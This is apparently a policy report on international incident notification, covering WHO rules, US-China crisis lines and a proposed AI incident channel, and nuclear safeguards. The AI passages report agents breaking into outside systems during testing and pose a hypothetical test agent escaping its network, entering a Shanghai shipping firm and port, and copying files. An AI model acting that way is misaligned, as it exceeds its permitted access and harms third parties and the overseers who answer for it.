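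An independent panel set up by WHO's director-general found in its interim report that China and WHO could have acted faster on the early signs, and that every country where COVID-19 was likely to be spreading should have begun containment at once, according to The Journal (2021). Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reported that the panel thought the alert system belonged to an "earlier analogue era". In its final report in May 2021, the panel argued that the outbreak probably already met the test for an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one. It recommended letting WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and visit sites at short notice.

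Governments did not grant WHO those inspection powers. The amendments they adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024 mostly concern preparation and assistance. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, note that they followed nearly two decades of experience with the rules. The amendments create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and add commitments on finance and access to medicines and vaccines. A new committee of member states will oversee implementation, but it can only advise and assist. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July, citing sovereignty. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*,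 sees the real challenge as building the capacity to implement them.

### Why states hide emergencies, and what makes them report

States that report honestly can suffer for it. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and South Africa promptly told WHO. Britain announced the next day that it would halt flights from the region, and other countries soon followed. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill in detecting the variant. The health regulations require states to justify such restrictions on scientific grounds, but there is no penalty for states that don't.

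Fear of blame can also discourage reporting, especially among the people who have to report first. Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning colleagues about the new disease. The city's mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information. A national government that intends to report within 24 hours may still be late because a local official was afraid to pass on the news.

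The cheating model from the start of this report helps to compare the remedies. Suppose a country that honestly reports an event suffers a loss of 10 from reduced trade and blame. If it hides the event and others find out, it suffers the same loss plus another 2 for having lied. Its expected loss from hiding is then 12 times the probability of discovery, so it does better by hiding whenever that probability is below 10/12, or about 0.83. Now suppose only countries that report promptly receive help worth 4. The net loss from reporting falls to 6, and the threshold probability falls to 0.5. If other states also agree not to impose needless travel bans, saving an honest reporter another 3, the threshold drops to 0.25.

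Outside detection has the strongest record of the remedies. At Chernobyl, discovery was almost certain once the wind turned towards Scandinavia, and Dobrynin's remark shows that at least one Soviet leader understood this. The Soviet Union still waited, so a high chance of discovery does not guarantee a prompt report, but it does limit how long a cover-up can last.

Offering help in exchange for information has worked. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries share such samples, and manufacturers that receive them commit to providing vaccines, medicines or other benefits in return. For nuclear accidents, governments adopted a convention on assistance on the same day as the one on notification, although Japan did not invoke the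 assistance convention after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Protection from blame is the weakest part of both treaties. A state can mark some details of a nuclear accident as confidential, but neither treaty shields a reporting state from claims for damages or hostile press coverage. Aviation offers a better model at the national level. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

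### What carries over to AI incidents

Some of these procedures would suit AI with little change. Governments could staff contact points around the clock, send a short first message and add details later. They could require a report before anyone knows the cause, as the health regulations do, and offer software fixes or technical advice to countries that report early. But the 24-hour limit looks too long for an attack that spreads within hours, so governments would also need an earlier alert.

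The biggest gap is that AI has no counterpart to radiation monitors. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident, identified a reactor as the source and narrowed down the location without help from Moscow. If an AI system breaks into a foreign network, the victim may notice the intrusion but be unable to tell whether an AI carried it out, which model it was or who was running it. A thief can copy a model's weights without leaving any sign that other countries could detect. An international body for AI incidents would therefore have to collect tips from victims, security researchers, cloud providers and employees, then ask the government concerned to verify them, as WHO does with unofficial reports of outbreaks.

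A government asked about an AI incident may know no more than the body asking. AI companies have the logs and test results, and often employ the only people who can interpret them. Fukushima's operator was also a private company, but Japan licensed its reactors and had a regulator with the authority to demand information. In a disease outbreak, hospitals see patients whether or not anyone wants the outbreak known. For a treaty on AI incidents to work, each party would first have to pass a law requiring companies to report incidents to an office that can alert foreign governments. California's 2025 law on advanced AI did part of this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. If a national law also allowed companies 15 days, a government could meet a 24-hour deadline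 for notifying other countries and still warn them more than two weeks after the company discovered the problem.

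## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They already have several crisis lines, but China has often declined to use them when relations were at their worst. The new channel could go unused for the same reason, and AI incidents are also technically difficult to describe.

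### The existing lines

The Beijing–Washington hotline, set up in 1998, is for the two countries' leaders. According to Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, followed in 2008. Calls on it require 48 hours' notice, so officials can use it to discuss a coming exercise but not to explain an accident as it unfolds. Since 1998, officers from both sides have also met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to review encounters between their ships and aircraft. These meetings resemble the annual reviews under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, but the US–China agreement contains no rules for captains to follow. The two militaries wrote voluntary rules in 2014.

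Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, see gaps in the speed, expertise, procedures and resilience of these lines. An officer answering a call can relay news of an AI malfunction but may be unable to judge how serious it is. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, and communication over the lines tends to stop during political disputes.

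### Calls that China did not take

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline between American and Chinese leaders went unanswered after two military incidents. In May 1999, an American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had relied on faulty maps. President Bill Clinton did not speak to his Chinese counterpart, Jiang Zemin, until a week later. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island.

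In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China retaliated by cancelling the maritime talks and two other sets of military meetings. It did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh judge that the cancellations made the line unusable in practice. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. On the day it was shot down, the American defence secretary asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

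China objects that crisis lines make risky American conduct safer. American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China's coast, and the fear of an uncontrolled clash is one of the few things that might discourage them. A reliable hotline would weaken that deterrent by making a clash less dangerous. Chinese critics compare it to a seat belt for a speeding driver, whom they would rather see slow down. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the United States kept up its patrols after 2001, when it had good reason to doubt that anyone would answer its calls. China's unresponsiveness therefore does not seem to have restrained the patrols much.

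Elmgren and Koh put more weight on politics. They describe the line's unavailability in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure. Refusing a call does a government little immediate harm, and the other side is certain to notice.

Chinese officials may also lack the authority to answer. China's defence minister does not command its forces, which take orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. In a crisis, the leadership may want to establish the facts and settle its position before anyone speaks to foreign officials. This could explain the first hours of silence in 2001. It explains the 2023 refusal less well, because the defence ministry gave a political reason for it.

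Ruhl thinks Washington and Moscow got into the habit of using crisis lines after the Cuban missile crisis, but that the United States and China have not. He also points to a case in which the military line reportedly worked. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military was worried about a surprise American attack around the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming and that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

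In 2020 the United States was reassuring China about something China feared. In the other four cases, the United States had just done something that China wanted to condemn, or had been involved in an accident that China blamed on it. Five cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but they suggest that an American warning about AI would be hardest to deliver when an American system had already done visible damage in China.

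Sending written notifications instead of telephoning could help, because a duty officer can receive a notification and pass it on even when no one is willing to take a call. Russia and the United States kept sending each other missile launch notices through their risk reduction centres during years when their leaders hardly spoke.

### From Geneva to the September summit

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss AI risks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office. A few weeks after the meeting, Ruhl warned that the talks would produce only discussion unless the diplomats soon agreed on practical measures.

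AI came up again in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would set up an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would also begin discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, probably within four to eight weeks. Trump spoke of "guardrails". Elmgren and Koh saw a hopeful sign in Xi's remark after the summit that the two sides should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels.

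Elmgren and Koh also thought that the two governments' fears were beginning to converge. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, appeared to have moved the US administration towards closer oversight of leading models. China's 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi had spoken of the danger of losing control of technology. Shared fear matters to Elmgren and Koh because China has sought concessions in the past for joining such arrangements, and a government that wants the channel for its own protection has less reason to demand them.

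On 20 September, after a weekend of talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move from opaque to more transparent, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

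Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published its summary of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government issued its own version the next day.

### Two texts for one agreement

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments. Each is only a few sentences long.

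| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
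| Channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference in dates is small, and the difference in names is probably smaller than it looks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so American officials probably have the same events in mind as their Chinese counterparts. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text does not use it. Almost everyone else uses "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and a future administration that returned to this meaning could argue that hardly any incident falls within the channel's scope. A written definition of an incident would remove the problem.

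Both summaries are political commitments. The governments published them separately, in the style of press releases, and nothing in the AI passages suggests that either intended to bind itself legally. A government that never built its end of the channel would not violate a treaty, though it would break its promise. The September texts also lack the 1963 hotline memorandum's requirement to keep each end of the line working.

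AI is seventh of the eight items in the full Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). According to a separate paragraph, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum would give the two countries a second route for handling accidents involving military AI, with its own text and officials. The AI channel might then stay open during a dispute that closed the military one.

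### What exists in December 2026

The AI talks began as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during the September round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why, a few days later, both governments promised a "next" exchange.

This arrangement has some merit, since the trade negotiators had already met for eight rounds, and Bessent and He have the authority to speak for their leaders. But the two governments quarrel most regularly over trade. The September summit extended their tariff truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data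 centres. If the incident channel stays within the trade talks, a dispute over chips could halt it, as the Taiwan visit halted the maritime talks.

China's Foreign Ministry has been supportive but vague. On 28 September, a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally. The spokesman replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but regarded the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

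Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary mentions none of these subjects. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

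On 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI exchange due that month. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. The day after the meeting, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

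The table compares what the governments have announced with what Elmgren and Koh recommended after the May summit.

| | Announced by the governments | Proposed by Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | None named | State Department with a technical agency; Chinese Foreign Ministry with the internet regulator |
| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", without a definition; Bessent speaks of "serious" ones | An AI failure or misuse that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
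| Deadline | None; Bessent speaks of swift notice | Faster than diplomatic cables and existing hotlines |
| Contents | Not specified | Facts and technical details in a standard form |
| Duty to send | None stated | None; participation is voluntary |

On this evidence, the channel is still a plan. The two governments may have privately settled details they have little reason to publish, such as telephone numbers and message formats. But they would have good reason to publish which events trigger the channel's use, because the companies that run the models need to know what to report to their own governments.

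### Who would run the channel

Elmgren and Koh want the line to be bilateral and narrow, formally recognized by both governments, with provisions for renewal. Officials would exchange routine messages in quiet periods to stay in practice. They would discuss only risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals.

The State Department would lead on the American side. It already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience staffing a line around the clock, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats will deal with AI models capable of cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers, would provide technical advice. It has agreements with major laboratories to test models before release. Elmgren and Koh suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center"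 with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, much as the nuclear centre has a diplomat in charge and a senior military officer as deputy.

China's Foreign Ministry would be the natural counterpart to the State Department. The head of its arms control department also coordinates the ministry's work on AI and has co-chaired a dialogue on the subject with Britain. But the ministry lacks technical expertise, which the Cyberspace Administration of China could supply. The Cyberspace Administration writes China's AI regulations and oversees the security assessments that models must undergo before release. It is close enough to the top leadership to get a message to the right people quickly. It is both a Communist Party body and a state agency, and Elmgren and Koh would have it take part as a state agency. They also consider putting it in charge of the Chinese end of the channel,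 which would involve technical staff immediately.

A civilian line should be less vulnerable than a military one when relations sour, though calls on the leaders' hotline during the Belgrade and Hainan crises also went unanswered. Chinese officials may also hesitate to describe their AI failures to CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China. Making the State Department the point of contact would reduce this problem but not remove it, since Chinese officials would assume that CAISI sees the messages.

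Elmgren and Koh divide the channel's work into three tiers, which determine when officials use the channel and how it operates. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing can happen when nothing is wrong, reporting follows a particular event, and response is the effort to contain that event. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because a report sounds like something a company owes its regulator.

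Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), to negotiate the definitions behind the messages sent over the line. Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for military and non-military matters. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two sides would introduce the structure in phases. The existing defence talks and the Defense Telephone Link would handle physical accidents involving military AI, such as a drone straying towards a ship.

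Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the maritime talks. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The 2022 cancellation counts against this argument, but the officers resumed their meetings in 2024. The definitions and forms that a dialogue produces remain usable even if its meetings are suspended for two years, whereas an emergency line suspended for that long is much less useful. This is a good reason to keep the dialogue and the line legally and organisationally separate, even if the same people designed both.

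Ruhl suggests going further than either proposal, with an agreement modelled on the US–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement of 1971. Under it, each country might also give notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI. The added disclosure is the proposal's weakness, because a government that announces a training run reveals something about its progress to its rival and gets little protection in return. The same imbalance helped to end the reports on missile locations under New START.

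### What should count as an incident

Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident covers only discrete, urgent events. A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not qualify, because gradual decline requires sustained repair work rather than an emergency message.

The definition is harder to apply to the accidents that AI companies have disclosed. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website for Australian health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. That summer, other companies disclosed that agents had broken into outside systems during testing. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, often using other software.

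The Australian break-in probably did not endanger anyone or require a large-scale response, so it would fall below Elmgren and Koh's threshold. But if the same model had entered a Chinese government website, officials in Beijing would have seen an unexplained intrusion from the United States. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

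The US–Russian launch notices cover harmless tests because these could look like attacks. An AI agreement could likewise cover incidents that might look like attacks as well as those that cause harm. Each government would send an urgent notice if an AI system endangered life or property on a large scale, and a routine notice if a system under its jurisdiction had entered a network in the other country without permission, however little damage it did. Routine notices would also keep the duty officers occupied in quiet months. The drawback is that every such break-in would become a matter between governments, even if a company might prefer to settle it quietly with the victim.

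Elmgren and Koh would bar accusations against either state from the channel. But when a break-in begins, the victim often does not know whether it comes from a state, a criminal or a faulty test, so the rule has to let either side ask about an incident before anyone has attributed it. The rule will also be hard to keep from the start. Bessent, who did much to create the channel, said in November that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the American lead was the best defence, as AsiaOne reported.

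The two sides could base the format of their messages on existing work. Elmgren and Koh point to a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and to existing databases and classifications of AI harms. Translating the categories into Chinese and testing them on past cases would show where the two sides disagree. For example, they might classify the Australian break-in differently depending on whether they focused on the damage, the skill the model had shown or the failure of its operator's controls.

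### A test that gets out

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a network that its engineers wrongly believe is sealed off from the internet. The agent gets into the computers of a shipping firm in Shanghai and two of its customers, one of them a port. It copies some files, and the port shuts down part of its system as a precaution.

The American company has the best evidence, because its logs record what the agent did and what instructions it had, but it might not read them closely until the test is over. The shipping firm can see an intruder working from rented American servers, as in many espionage operations. It cannot tell that the intruder is an AI system, let alone one being tested.

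The Chinese government would probably learn of the break-in before the American government. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The American company might have no equivalent duty, because California's law on advanced AI defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers may also advise it to wait, since admitting the break-in could expose it to legal claims in both countries.

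The first message might therefore be a question from China, without a prior American warning. Under Elmgren and Koh's arrangement, the Cyberspace Administration would pass the details to the Foreign Ministry, which would ask the State Department whether the servers belonged to an American AI developer. CAISI would then have to contact the laboratories one by one. Its agreements with them are a good start, but to answer Beijing reliably, it would need the power to demand information from every company, including those without agreements. A port that has shut down part of its system would want an answer well within the 24 hours that the health regulations allow.

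If the company discovered the break-in first, it could warn the shipping firm directly. This would be the fastest way to stop the damage, and an agreement should not prevent it. But the Chinese government would still want to hear from the American government that it had not been behind the intrusion, and a company cannot speak for its government.

A useful first message would contain very little about the model.

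| Information | Use to the recipient | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the intrusion and addresses of the servers | Finding every affected computer | Low, once the company has stopped using those servers |
| Systems entered and files copied | Judging the damage | Embarrassment and possible legal claims |
| Whether the agent has stopped, and when | Deciding whether to disconnect networks | Low |
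| A statement that no government agency ordered it | Deciding how to respond | Low if true |
| Software flaws the agent used | Repairing them | High if other users have not yet fixed them |
| The model's identity, abilities and training | Judging the risk of a repeat | High |

The United States should send the first four items at once. The software flaws are harder to share, because a description that helps the port repair its system could also help an intelligence service break into others. The United States could tell the firm how to close the hole without fully explaining how the agent got in, or it could wait until the software's maker releases a fix. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, also thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The sender should leave out the model's training methods, because the recipient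 does not need them to contain the damage.

### Accident or attack

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message, since an intelligence service that had been caught could also claim that a test had gone wrong.

A complete list of the systems the agent entered would be the best evidence of good faith. Listing every intrusion would embarrass the company but do it little other harm, while a spy would lose access that the victims might never have discovered. Chinese investigators could compare the list with their own records. If they found the agent's traces on a computer that the Americans had left out, they would have reason to doubt the rest of the account, although the company might have missed that computer by mistake. Investigators could also easily check a promise to shut down the agent at a stated time, since activity from its servers should then stop.

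How much such evidence would reassure Beijing depends on how suspicious it was at first. As a rough illustration, suppose that a full and accurate list is four times as likely to arrive after an accident as after an attack, that an end to the activity at the promised time is three times as likely, and that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, the evidence raises the odds of an accident to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 0.92. If Beijing starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an attack, the same evidence raises the probability of an accident to only about 0.57, which would reassure few governments.

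Regular exchanges can make later notices more credible, because Chinese officials who have received accurate notices about several minor break-ins have some reason to believe the next one. But after a long series of accidents, even a government that accepted each explanation might conclude that the companies were reckless. It might also suspect that an intelligence service had begun to hide its operations among the accidents.

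The company's logs could settle many of these doubts. On the first day, the company could send the State Department a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files. The State Department could pass the code to Beijing without revealing the logs' contents. If the two governments later agreed to let a few specialists read the relevant parts, the specialists could confirm that nobody had changed them since. A matching code would not rule out that someone had falsified the logs before the fingerprint was taken. Under a voluntary channel that carries only messages, Beijing would also have no right to see the logs.

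## Nuclear safeguards: inspection backed by the Security Council

Nuclear safeguards give inspectors a legal right to enter, whereas the health regulations let a government keep foreign investigators out. A state that turns nuclear inspectors away risks sanctions from the UN Security Council. No other arms control system has combined inspection with punishment for so long, so people who want an international authority for AI often propose copying it.

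### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded nuclear devices before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's checks that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

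Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Other states have resented this double standard from the start, but it made the treaty easier to enforce, because the Council never has to punish a state with a veto for having nuclear weapons.

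### From declaration to referral

A state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material, along with the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does for cash. At the end of an accounting period, staff measure what is physically there and work out the difference:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

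Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and measures 115 kg at the end. Five kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken the plutonium, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. In a large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, 80 kg could disappear within the margin of error.

That is ten times the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in making it. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and makes up at least a fifth of such uranium.

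Inspectors need to notice missing material sooner when it would take less work to turn into a bomb. The table combines the conversion times with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 edition.

| Material taken | Time needed to make bomb components | Goal for detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
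| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a well-prepared state could finish its components before the next monthly check.

During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items and take measurements. They use seals and cameras to monitor the site between visits. They have to allow for dummy fuel assemblies, falsified records and material borrowed from another plant for the day. They plan their sampling to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss where they want high assurance and a 20 per cent chance where they accept low assurance. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. At that limit, a hundred tests would produce about five false alarms, so inspectors first respond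 to a discrepancy by asking questions.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the case goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. When the Board finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes them.

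The Board is a political body. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and the Board expressed serious concern without finding a breach. The amount was tiny and South Korea had cooperated, but it also had powerful allies.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. They checked the fuel Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere. The IAEA could in principle demand a special inspection, but it had never used that power to look for undeclared activity.

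After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military site with large magnets for separating uranium isotopes. Iraq's nuclear programme was much bigger than the IAEA or foreign intelligence services had believed. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had started a crash plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, hoping to act before the next inspection.

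In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Existing agreements already allowed some of the new steps, such as wiping surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium. Others needed new consent from states, and in 1997 the Board approved a model text for these, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and let inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) regard the changes after 1991 as the most significant in the history of safeguards.

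The Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let full inspections begin until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites where it seemed to have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and then announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in breach and reported it to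 the Security Council.

The Council responded with a resolution that urged North Korea to comply and imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

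The Council imposed sanctions five days after the test. By the end of 2017, after five more tests and many missile launches, it had banned most of North Korea's exports, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating more than 13 years before its first nuclear test, so the failure came after detection, as Iklé had feared. Unlike the caught cheater in the model, North Korea kept its gain, the plutonium. When a state can keep what it gained by cheating, even certain detection deters it only if the penalty outweighs the value of the bomb. In the early 1990s, China opposed sanctions and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, so North Korea could expect only weak penalties.

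### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for some 18 years. The Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* lists the six resolutions the Council then adopted between 2006 and 2010. Four imposed or tightened sanctions, with Russian and Chinese support.

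In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. For ten years, it could enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If it refused access to a suspected site, five of the deal's eight participants could order it to open the site, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an order even by voting together. The whole procedure could take no more than 24 days.

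Critics objected that the main limits would expire, but the deal broke down long before they did. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, and had stopped applying the protocol.

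The US government called the deal a "non-binding political arrangement" in a letter the United Nations circulated in 2020. On that view, the United States broke no treaty by leaving. Iran maintained that the United States had violated the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal. Either way, the United States suffered no penalty, and Iran lost much of the trade it had accepted the limits to gain. A government negotiating limits on its AI industry could reasonably ask what it would get if the stronger party walked away.

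### How snapback turned the veto around

The negotiators of 2015 expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then veto new sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which lifted the earlier sanctions on conditions, therefore included a three-step procedure known as "snapback".

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
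2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the old sanctions off. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, all six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The change in what the Council votes on reversed the effect of a veto.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
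|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions off |
| Nine votes in favour and no veto | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay off |
| A permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Too few members vote in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Any one permanent member in the deal could therefore bring the sanctions back. The resolution put some limits on this power, which was to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed, and the accusing state could halt the process by reporting that the problem had been resolved. The Council also declared that the deal set no precedent for other states or for international law, and so avoided offering snapback as a general model.

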